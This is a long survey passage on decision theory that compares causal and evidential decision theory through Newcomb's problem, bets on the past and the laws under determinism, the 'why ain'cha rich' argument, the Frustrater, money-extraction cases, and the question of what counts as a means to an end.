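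A causal theorist wants her to endorse D in the first and to take the bonus in the second, as a two-boxer takes the $1,000. Write R(X) for her probability for X on the supposition that she raises her hand, and N(X) for her probability on the supposition that she doesn't. Then

N(not D) ≥ N(H) ≥ R(H) ≥ R(D).

The first step holds because if she doesn't raise her hand and H is true, D must be false. The middle step must hold for her to prefer the bonus however small it is compared with the prize. The last step holds because if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. Since N(not D) is the value of denying D and R(D) is the value of endorsing it, denying D is at least as good as endorsing it, even though she thinks D is probably true.

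Wedgwood's benchmark theory avoids the proof because it compares acts within each state instead of averaging outcomes on a supposition. One could also avoid the proof by holding the laws fixed in one decision and the past in the other. Elga points out that this requires an account of how the decision determines which to hold fixed, and that a choice combining the two bets would be especially awkward for this approach. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* develops a version of CDT in which context plays a similar role in determining what is held fixed. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT by treating the laws as predictors and appealing to how an agent's credences change as she decides.

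### Leaving out the outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, want to keep counterfactuals but ignore some of them. It may be true that if P holds and the agent raised her arm, she would win $10. But she knows that she could win it only if something broke a law, so the counterfactual gives her no reason to raise her arm. In their selective causal decision theory, she proceeds in three steps:

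1. She strikes out every combination of an act and a state that she knows would violate the laws.
2. For each act, she adjusts her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. She calculates causal expected utility with the adjusted credences.

In Kment's first bet, the agent strikes out winning $10 and losing $10, so raising her arm is worth −$1 and leaving it down is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, she does not know which outcomes the laws exclude, even if she believes in determinism. She therefore strikes out nothing and takes both boxes.

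This looks like EDT, since the agent ignores P when she considers an act that would prove it false. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she ignores the outcome because the laws rule it out, which makes it futile to aim for, and not because her act is evidence against P. When an act is only strong evidence against a state, as two-boxing is against a full box, she still gives that state its full weight, whereas an evidentialist would give it less. They leave open whether she must know that an outcome would break a law, be certain of it, or only be very confident of it.

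The bet on the laws needs a separate repair, because Alice does not know what L determines. Williamson and Sandgren offer two. The first uses impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but she acts differently anyway. On the second, Alice's bet is about the laws of this world, which a miracle in another possible world would not change. Either way, she should affirm L. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz had suggested something close to the first repair but worried about how to assign a value to a contradictory outcome. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

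Kment thinks striking out whole outcomes is too crude. Suppose yesterday somebody tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. If the agent raises her arm, she now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she leaves it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. The laws allow her to win or lose with either act, so by Kment's calculation she strikes out nothing. Raising her arm is then worth 0.6p + 0.4, and leaving it down is worth 0.6p. But if she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If she leaves it down, she has a 60% chance of winning. Selective CDT favours raising her arm, the worse bet, because it counts wins that the laws rule out along with wins that they allow.

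### Whether she has a decision to make

James Joyce denies that the bet on the past is a genuine decision. He argues that if every state in an agent's decision table already entails an act, she is working out what she will do instead of choosing it. Ordinary decisions are still possible in a deterministic world. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave her act open. An agent offered the bet on the past can't use states that leave her act open, because her winnings depend on what the past and the laws determine.

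It is odd, though, that a person should stop being able to choose just because she has money on the answer. Sandgren and Williamson add that some advice is clearly better than other advice in such cases. Suppose Barbara is practically certain that a bet would lose her $100, and Ian is practically certain that it would win him $200. We should not give them the same advice merely because every state in the table determines an act.

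If the agent is unsure about determinism, Joyce would have her evaluate her options on the assumption that it is false. Kment tests this with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| She bets that it is true | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She bets that it is false | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the first column and bet that determinism is false, risking a million dollars for one dollar, even if she is almost certain that determinism is true.

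In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed argues that CDT can avoid the problem posed by the bet on the laws only if it is modified in a way that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody can act otherwise if determinism is true. If an agent's options include only acts that the past and the laws allow, she has one option in a deterministic world and nothing to decide. Ahmed takes this as a reason to reject CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he describes "soft determinism", the view that an agent is free to take either bet even though a determining cause of her choice has existed at every past time. He thinks decision theory should apply to the choices people actually face, whether or not those choices are free in the incompatibilist's sense.

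Some causal theorists might welcome incompatibilism on other grounds. A familiar argument for it holds that an agent can do nothing about the past or the laws, and so nothing about what they entail. Dorr observes that this argument has the same structure as the argument about the blink. Since everyone rejects a premise of the blink argument, an incompatibilist needs a special reason to keep the corresponding premise about what people are able to do. This does not refute incompatibilism, but causal theorists who rely on it to rescue their theory of choice would have to supply that reason.

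### Kment's hybrid

An agent who uses the causal formula has a reason to consider only acts that the facts allow. For each act A, the formula uses the value of "A and K", where K describes how things stand outside her influence. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, notes that if K includes the whole past and the laws, determinism makes K incompatible with at least one of her options. For any such option, "A and K" is impossible, so the formula has no value to use.

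Kment builds a theory around this difficulty. He calls the facts that her decision does not causally affect the unaffected facts. An act's real value is the value of the outcome it would have in possible worlds that share all of those facts with ours. It has no real value if the facts rule it out, so she should evaluate it on the assumption that they don't. Let ◇A be the proposition that the unaffected facts leave A possible, and let D now mean that they settle whether she does A. Kment derives

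U(A) = P(D | ◇A) × V(A | D) + P(not D | ◇A) × C(A | not D),

where V is the evidential value and C is the causal one. She uses EDT so far as she thinks the facts determine her act and CDT so far as she thinks they don't, and averages the results.

In the bet on the past she is certain of D, so she leaves her arm down. In Newcomb's problem the answer depends on her view of determinism. Suppose that she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever she takes, whether or not determinism is true. If she gives determinism a credence of 10%, half of that belongs to cases in which one-boxing is impossible. She sets those aside when she evaluates one-boxing, so her credence in determinism falls to 5/95, or about 5.3%. The same is true of two-boxing. The results are:

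| Credence in determinism | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | about $526,000 | about $475,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing comes out ahead once the agent's credence that something in the past settled her choice reaches about 0.2%, because the evidential part of the sum favours one-boxing by $979,000 and the causal part opposes it by $1,000. With these numbers, a two-boxer who adopts Kment's theory has to be nearly certain that nothing did.

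Kment also has to give up the usual dominance principle, which favors two-boxing because it is better whether the box is full or empty. He restricts the principle to cases where the agent's credence in each state is the same whichever option she assumes to be possible. The bet on the past gives him an independent reason for this restriction, because raising her arm is better in either state but still costs her a dollar. A causal theorist who agrees that she shouldn't raise her arm can no longer defend two-boxing by dominance alone.

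The theory has another awkward result. Suppose she is certain that the past and the laws give one of her two acts a chance of 99.99% without determining which she performs. Her options are then worth $500,000 and $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past and the laws do determine her act, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising if she should assess each act on the assumption that it is possible, because her credences on that assumption jump too. This explains the source of the jump, but it will not reassure anyone who doubts that such a small difference should matter so much.

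The theory can also imply that she should bet against her evidence. Suppose she is 70% confident in a deterministic theory L. She gives 60% to L being true and determining that she will deny it, and 10% to L being true and determining that she will affirm it. The other 30% goes to indeterministic laws that leave both acts open. Her probability of affirming L is one in seven whether L is true or false. To evaluate affirming L, she sets aside the 60%, which leaves a chance of 10/40, or 25%, that she would speak truly. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the 10%, which leaves a chance of 30/90, or 33%. So she should deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it closely resembles the advice to Alice that made CDT look wrong.

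### A predictor who is never wrong

Many people who would take both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate hesitate when she is certain to be right. Two outcomes then seem impossible, leaving a choice between $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Evidentialists describe the problem this way. According to Weirich, causal theorists reply that taking one box still gives up a sure $1,000.

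Howard Sobel denied that an agent who is certain the predictor is infallible can coherently treat Newcomb's Problem as a choice. If she regards herself as free to take either box, she has to treat a false prediction as possible, and she is certain that it is not. Sandgren and Williamson object that this argument would make every choice incoherent for someone who believes in determinism, because the past and the laws of nature are always an infallible predictor. A compatibilist can say that the agent is able to do something she is certain not to do.

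Some of these philosophers think it matters whether a predictor is always right by luck or because the laws guarantee it. On Kment's view, an agent who is certain that nothing determines her act should take both boxes, even if she is sure that the prediction is correct. She should take only one if facts her act does not affect guarantee a correct prediction. Selective CDT also seems to favour one box when she knows that a wrong prediction would break a law. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that Sandgren and Williamson can secure two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, as they had hoped to.

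Ahmed thinks the predictor's infallibility should make no difference to the agent's choice. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, he calls the contrary view irrational and attributes it to a cognitive illusion. Sandgren and Williamson describe his argument, which treats a fallible predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. With a 99% predictor, the agent has a 99% chance of choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and a 1% chance of choosing between nothing and $1,001,000. If she would take one box in the first case, the odds and the stakes favour taking one box in the lottery too.

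Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causal calculation cannot use "right" and "wrong" as its states. Causal theorists made the same objection to those columns in the original problem. The argument therefore won't persuade a convinced two-boxer, who can take both boxes against either kind of predictor. It is a bigger problem for people who want to change their answer only when the last 1% of doubt disappears.

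### One road or many

We naturally imagine a choice as a fork in a road, with one past behind the agent and several futures ahead, from which she picks one. Lewis's miracles fit this picture, since each possible act branches off from the same history just before she performs it. An act can then serve her ends only by affecting the future.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed suggests picturing the agent's options as roads that were always separate instead of as a fork in one road. If determinism is true, a world in which she raises her arm and a world in which she leaves it down have always differed. Usually the earlier differences are microscopic and nobody cares about them, so picturing a fork does no harm. In the bet on the past, her payoff depends on one of those differences, and she should choose the road on which P was true from the start. Her choice does not change the past,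 just as taking one road does not change where another began.

Dorr also thinks that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, but he still takes both boxes. He compares the agent's actual history with the most similar one in which she acts otherwise, where the opaque box has the same contents. An evidentialist compares all the histories in which she takes one box with all those in which she takes two, and in most of the one-box histories the box was already full. Accepting that different acts have different pasts therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem by itself, because a causal theorist can accept this and still ask what would have happened in the history most like the agent's own.

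## Whether ending up richer shows that a choice was rational

One-boxers have a simpler argument than any about roads or pasts, which is that they end up with more money. By 1981, Lewis reported, they had taken to asking two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" There is a reasonable thought behind the taunt. Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants money, so a theory whose followers reliably get less of it looks like bad advice. (*Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar appeal to success on behalf of its own theory.)

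### The argument and the usual reply

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, distinguishes two versions of the argument. One version assumes that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return, meaning the average return of the people who make it. But that average is just the option's news value, so the assumption is evidential decision theory (EDT) under another name, and no defender of causal decision theory (CDT) will grant it. The better version is an inference to the best explanation:

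1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

Causal theorists accept the first premise, which follows from the description of the predictor. Schwarz, for instance, thinks two-boxing is rational but acknowledges that most two-boxers leave with $1,000. Causal theorists reject the second premise, as Gibbard and Harper did in 1978 and Lewis and Joyce did later.

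Wells explains why with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is much richer because of his eye colour, not because he leaves $1,000 behind every month. Green could not have done better with the boxes in front of him. An evidentialist agrees, because someone who knows his own eye colour learns nothing about it from his choice.

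Suppose Newcomb's predictor looks for a brain feature that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Causal theorists explain the one-boxers' wealth in the same way. Spencer and Wells ask us to picture each person choosing in a room. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000. A person can choose badly in the rich room and still leave with more than someone who chooses well in the poor one.

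The obvious reply is that eye colour has nothing to do with how a person decides, whereas the predictor fills the box because of how she decides. A two-boxer who complains about her room is therefore complaining about an effect of how she chooses. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor rewards people whom he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so it is false to say that he rewards irrationality.

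A causal theorist can accept both points. The feature of the brain that the predictor detected may well be what makes a one-boxer choose as she does. But by the time she chooses, the predictor has already filled the box, and she can only decide whether to take the other box as well. A two-boxer can therefore wish she had the one-boxer's brain without wishing she had made the same choice. This is a good answer to the question of whether taking both boxes was a mistake, but it is less satisfying as an answer to whether there is something wrong with a way of deciding that keeps leaving people with an empty box.

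An argument from wealth can also be used against evidentialists. When both boxes are transparent, Greene points out, followers of EDT and CDT both tend to end up poor, because the million goes to people who would leave the $1,000 behind. Evidentialists can reply that, among people who have already seen a full box, those who take everything are $1,000 richer. So it matters whether we compare people before or after they see what is in the boxes.

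### Cases in which evidentialists lose

Lewis looked for a case that would raise the same problem for evidentialists and concluded that there was none. A two-boxer is certain, as she chooses, that the predictor has rewarded the choice she thinks irrational. An evidentialist can never be in that position, because if she were certain that a choice came with a reward, EDT would recommend that choice.

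Someone can still take money from an evidentialist, for example by charging her for not looking into the opaque box. Wells does not think this helps causal theorists, because evidentialists who pay the charge are still richer than causal theorists who don't. The richest people look into the box and then take only that box even if it is empty, which both sides consider irrational.

Another case, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, involves blackmail. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code sends it a message worded so that paying him a smaller sum becomes strong evidence that there is no scandal. If the agent follows EDT, it pays. The researcher can foresee this, so he sends the message when there is no scandal, which is nearly always, and the agent gets nothing for its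 money.

Frank Arntzenius tried to build a case in which causal theorists end up richer. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever she is told, because she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. Always backing the Red Sox costs her an average of 70 cents a game, while always backing the Yankees would earn her an average of 70 cents.

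Wells reports Ahmed and Huw Price's answer. Before the predictor speaks, the evidentialist expects bets on the Red Sox to do badly, but EDT does not yet recommend them. After the announcement, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, but by then she expects those bets to do better than bets on the Yankees, and among people who have heard the same announcement, they do. The objection works only if we combine EDT's advice after the announcement with her expectations before it. Wells adds that a causal theorist could not be sure of always backing the Yankees. If she knows that she will lose her bet, then the more confident she is that she will back the Yankees, the more confident she must be that they will lose, which makes her choice as unstable as the one in Death in Damascus.

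### Wells's case with equal opportunities

Wells therefore starts from a case where luck favours neither choice. A distributor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box, and on tails, an invoice for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, but may take it free or buy it for $3,000. She should take it free, and people who do so end up richer on average because they choose better.

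He then adds a predictor and a light. After the distributor has filled the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it, and sets the light as follows:

| | Cheque in the box | Invoice in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: she takes it free | On | Decided by a fair coin |
| Forecast: she buys it | Decided by a fair coin | Off |

The agent may look at the light for nothing before she chooses, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without seeing it. If the predictor is always right, the average results, leaving out the fee, are:

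| | If the light is on | If the light is off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| She takes it free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she looks and the light is on. If she buys, the predictor foresaw it, and the light could then be on only if the box held the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice. EDT therefore favours buying, and it also favours buying when the light is off. Yet taking the box free is better overall by $3,000. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because buyers see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box free see it on three-quarters of the time.

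An evidentialist, whom Wells calls Eva, can foresee all this. If she looks, she will buy, which she expects to cost her $2,000. So she pays the fee, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000. Casey, a causal theorist, looks, ignores what the light would indicate about her choice, takes the box free, and gains an average of $1,000. Wells shows that Eva would still pay if the predictor were only 99% reliable.

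This time, a fair coin determines what goes in everybody's box, so Eva can't attribute her losses to worse opportunities. Wells concludes that the best explanation of her losses is that EDT gives irrational advice, and he rejects the theory.

An evidentialist might again answer, as Ahmed and Price do, that among people who see the same light, buyers do better on average than people who take the box free, as the table shows. That defends what Eva would do after looking, but not the fee, which she pays before she sees anything. When she pays it, she expects, by her own credences, to lose $1,000, while someone who looked and then took the box free could expect to gain $1,000.

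Another reply is that Eva loses only because she cannot bind herself. If she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend that she do so. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued that bad results caused by an inability to bind oneself don't count against a theory. Wells answers, correctly, that Casey cannot bind herself either and still does better, so this shared inability does not explain the difference between them. But a person who follows neither theory, and simply makes the best plan in advance and keeps to it, would also gain $1,000. The case shows that Eva's later choice defeats her earlier aim, which is a real fault, but it does not show that one has to reason causally to avoid it.

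### Refusing a sure $40

Spencer and Wells take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they also devised the Frustrater, one of the best-known cases against CDT and the basis for Gallow's version. In the original, the sure $40 is in an envelope, and boxes A and B together contain $100. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, he put the whole $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

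According to CDT, she should never take the envelope. Whatever the predictor did, the contents of A and B add up to $100, so their expected values by her credences add up to $100 too. At least one box therefore has an expected value of $50 or more, while the envelope is worth $40. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly divided, people who take a box receive an average of only $7.50.

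The reply about rich and poor rooms does not apply here, because every room contains $140. Spencer and Wells make the same point about their case of the black and white boxes. In one version, the predictor foresees 90% of right-handed choices but only half of left-handed ones, and the agent gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. CDT favours the right hand, but right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50, even though every room holds $105.

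Some everyday cases have the same structure. A commuter can go home by ferry or by either of two highways. She knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and that the other is much slower, but not which is which. She also believes that commuters think alike, so whichever highway she picks is probably the slow one. Taking the ferry seems sensible.

Spencer and Wells again appeal to stability to explain how someone who takes the envelope can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing still looks best after the agent decides on it, whereas in the Frustrater, deciding on any option would make another look better. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard the verdicts are to reconcile.

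A causal theorist could instead put the appeal of the envelope down to caution. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than an option's worst outcome. On one such weighting, she squares that chance. Suppose that she is 50% confident that the predictor expected the envelope, and 25% confident of each of the other predictions. She then has a 75% chance of finding at least $50 in box A, and a 25% chance of finding $100, so box A is worth

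50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25,

which is less than 40. She may therefore take the envelope. If such caution is irrational, Solomon argues, then so is the intuition that she should take the envelope, and CDT has nothing to answer for.

This works for those credences, but they may change. If deciding on the envelope makes her 90% confident that the predictor expected it, with the remaining 10% split evenly, box A is worth 45.25 by the same calculation and she should change her mind. Solomon concedes that someone who is sure enough of that prediction will always prefer a box. He adds that defending the envelope for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk, requires appealing to what people who take a box get on average, a kind of reasoning that causal theorists have already rejected for Newcomb's problem.

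The number of choices she has also matters. If she must first decide whether to rule out the envelope, and only then choose between the boxes, CDT usually recommends the envelope. At the first stage, she treats her later choice between A and B as a fact about the world, and she expects it to go badly. In *Frustration and Delay*, one of two boxes holds $1 million and the other holds nothing, and a brain scan has already detected which one she will end up taking. She may pick a box now, or accept $1,000 and pick in five minutes. She thinks picking now gives her at least an even chance of a million, but she likewise expects to pick the empty box if she waits. So she declines the $1,000, and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

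### Buying a box that is probably empty

The agent in the Frustrater never loses money she already had, but the buyer in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) does. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her prediction is right 75% of the time.

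If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses 25 cents. EDT therefore recommends keeping the dollar.

To see why CDT recommends buying, let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted no purchase. Each box contains $3 unless she predicted he would buy it, so the chance of finding the money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents. As soon as he has paid, he will regard the box as 75% likely to be empty and regret buying it.

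With $3 in the boxes, the seller has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make a profit. If she is right only 51% of the time, she can still make a profit by putting in $2.02 instead. The buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, and the seller pays out about 99 cents on average. People are at least that predictable in similar games. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

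Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects to lose 25 cents by doing so. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

This case is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem in one respect, because the buyer loses money that he was free to keep. In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist only misses out on a reward, and a theory can hardly be at fault merely because somebody chooses to reward people who reject it. Comparing the buyer's opportunities with a non-buyer's doesn't help CDT much either. Someone whom the seller expects to buy nothing faces two full boxes, and a causal theorist can fairly call him wasteful for passing up a profit of $2, but he still has his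 dollar.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the argument depends on a version of CDT he rejects, one that uses the credences an agent has before deliberating. On his version, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. Buying either box fails that test, as does buying nothing, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can foresee the buyer's indecision but not how it will end, the buyer has an even chance of finding the $3 and makes an average profit of 50 cents. The buyer then does better than an evidentialist and has no reason to pay on Monday.

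If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz suggests that rationality may then not settle what to do, and that people who expect to buy a box foolishly would be sensible to pay the 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer object to relying on the buyer's luck in surprising the seller. A computer program cannot surprise a seller who has read its code, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program could follow CDT. The seller might also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that a buyer will choose at random.

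They also consider repairs to CDT. An agent who follows on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday avoids the 20-cent loss, but he still buys a box if there is no Monday offer. An agent who keeps several sets of credences, and judges each option by the set on which it looks worst, declines both boxes in the sale and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The second repair seems more promising, though it gives up the idea that an agent should maximise expected utility by a single set of credences.

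Gallow found a case that doesn't depend on which option an agent starts out favouring. The agent picks one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. If she is going to swap, her current box probably holds the debt, so swapping saves her $100. If she is going to keep her box, the next one probably holds $100. Either way, swapping leaves her $40 better off after the fee, so CDT recommends it. When the prediction is right, an agent who swaps loses $60, while an evidentialist who keeps her box breaks even.

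As Schwarz reports, Gallow doesn't think that causal theorists can blame the bad result on their opportunities here. He defends them by comparing the earlier and later selves of one person to separate agents, who can each act sensibly and together bring about a bad result. Schwarz finds this unconvincing, because both selves want to maximise the same total. He thinks the opportunities are unequal, because the predictor leaves a debt in the first box that a causal theorist picks and nothing in the first box that an evidentialist picks. The causal theorist did not cause the debt by picking that box, since the predictor would have put a debt in whichever box she was going to pick first. This argument is consistent with what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem, and it will persuade people who already accept what they say.

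### Testing acts and testing theories

So far, which theory wins has depended on the case. Greene proposes to test theories more systematically, as a pharmacologist tests drugs, but with thought experiments instead of trials. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and if they chose at random they would match half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought that a rule that works is rational, even if no one can derive it from axioms.

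Greene thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary in an experiment that tests which choice makes people richer. If we vary the act and control for everything it does not cause, including the prediction, two-boxing brings $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we instead vary a person's decision theory, starting before the prediction, the prediction changes too, and people whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million in both versions. In the smoking lesion problem, where smoking itself is harmless, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so smoking comes out better in both experiments.

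Greene says that in a fair test, people must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and their rewards must not depend on the name of their theory. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is not evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who receive a flu drug is not evidence against the drug. Newcomb's predictor meets the condition on rewards because he responds to the choice he expects, not to the theory behind it. But if he made his prediction before the agent was born, her theory could not have caused it. Greene says a test of such a case would measure whatever produced the agent, not how well she decides.

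Sjölander gives this idea a mathematical form. He imagines a policy-maker who can choose which decision theory everybody will follow, perhaps through education. The score of a theory is people's average utility if everybody follows it. He proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT under two assumptions:

1. People's beliefs about the averages that their theory uses are correct.
2. The theory they follow affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

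The reason is simple. With correct beliefs about the same population, everyone who follows EDT chooses the same act, and so does everyone who follows CDT. Given the second assumption, the score is then just the average result of having everybody perform that act, and CDT by definition picks the act for which this is highest. (A theory on which people maximise their own utility, and not the population's average, scores higher still. If smoking would be good for 70% of people and bad for the rest, CDT has everyone smoke, whereas on the more personal theory only the 70% do.)

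Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the theory a person follows may affect the prediction directly. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises if everybody follows CDT instead of EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, switching everybody to CDT gains each person $1,000 but loses them an average of Δ × $1,000,000. CDT scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001.

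Which theory leaves people richer depends on how the predictor works. If he goes by age, sex and education, a school course that converts everyone to CDT will not change his forecasts. People then end up $1,000 richer with CDT than with EDT, even if his record before the course was excellent. If he reads eye movements or brain activity that change with a person's theory, his forecasts may change with the theory in almost every case, and people would then end up nearly $1 million richer with EDT. The policy-maker cannot learn which of these is true from the predictor's accuracy among people as they are now.

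A computer simulation can make the same contest look more settled than it is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that compares policies by the worst result it considers possible for each. They gave it a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A policy is a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), where a is his accuracy. The average reward is therefore

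11 − 10a + p(20a − 11).

When a is above 0.55, a higher p is better, so the best policy is always taking one box, while below 0.55 it is always taking both. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. The program chose the best policy throughout, averaged over 1,000 rounds at each accuracy.

Aryal and colleagues present this as a success where classical decision theories fail to capture the structure of the problem. But they told the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and 55% is the threshold at which EDT switches to one box when the amounts are $1 and $10. One-boxing earns more on average above 55% because the program chooses a policy and the predictor responds to that policy. If they had fixed the prediction first and let the program vary only its act, two-boxing would have earned $1 more at every accuracy.

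For the original amounts and a predictor who is 99% accurate, the possible tests come out like this:

| What the test varies | What it holds fixed | Which choice earns more |
|---|---|---|
| The act | The prediction | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| The act, and whatever it is evidence for | Only facts about which the act is no evidence | One box, by $979,000 |
| The policy, which the predictor reads | His way of reading it | One box, by $979,000 |
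| The theory, before the prediction | His method of forecasting | One box, if Δ is above 0.001 |
| The theory, after the prediction | The prediction | Two boxes, by $1,000 |

A causal theorist can accept all of these results. She would advise the policy-maker to teach one-boxing if the lessons would change enough predictions, but she would still take both boxes once the predictor had made its prediction. A high score for one-boxing theories refutes her view only if the rational act is whatever the highest-scoring theory recommends, which she denies.

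The Frustrater and the sale are more serious for her because she tends to lose even on the test she prefers, which holds the prediction fixed and varies only the act. A typical buyer of box 1, whose purchase the seller foresaw, loses $1. Given the same prediction, he would have lost nothing by buying nothing and gained $2 by buying box 2, so he made the worst of the three choices. Someone who takes box A when the predictor expected it also makes the worst choice, since she leaves with nothing while the envelope holds $40 and box B holds $100. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can at least say that, given the prediction, no other choice would have paid her more.

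## Whether a neutral standard of instrumental rationality remains

Comparing winnings doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which comparison is fair. An instrumentalist, who thinks that being rational is just taking suitable means to one's ends, might hope to settle it by looking more closely at what a means is, or at what one-boxers and two-boxers really want. If neither helps, she could give each side's theory some weight in the decision.

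### What counts as a means

If a means to an end is just something that causes it, the instrumentalist should take both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind does not cause the million to be there. But philosophers also count parts and preconditions of an end as means to it. And an act that would cause an end is not always worth doing. For example, someone who wants a window broken has no need to throw a rock at it if another rock is about to break it.

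Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, counts an act as a means to an end if it makes the end more probable than the worst available act would. Suppose that a nuclear warhead is on its way, and that an interceptor already in the air has a 50% chance of stopping it. Firing a second interceptor would raise the chance to 75%, and sending an electromagnetic pulse would raise it to 70%. The pulse has a 40% chance of being what stops the warhead, compared with 25% for the second interceptor, which helps only if the first one misses. Bedke still thinks there is more reason to fire the second interceptor, because it makes the end more probable, even though it is less likely to play a part in bringing the end about.

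This seems to favor one-boxing, since the million is 99% probable if the agent takes one box and 1% probable if she takes both. But Bedke also considers a boxer who always makes a small telltale movement before he punches. He is more likely to land a punch when he makes the movement, yet the movement is not a means to landing one. So for an act to be a means to an end, the act itself has to make the end more probable. Bedke remarks that one-boxing arguably does not do this, because the million became more probable earlier, when the predictor detected whatever disposes the agent to take one box.

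An evidentialist could turn another of Bedke's arguments against this remark. Bedke opposes adding further conditions to the definition because they would sometimes steer an agent away from the act that makes her ends most probable. The evidentialist will say that "make" is already such a condition. Bedke can answer that an act that merely indicates an end does not make that end more probable. They are then disagreeing about the word "make", as one-boxers and two-boxers disagreed about "serve".

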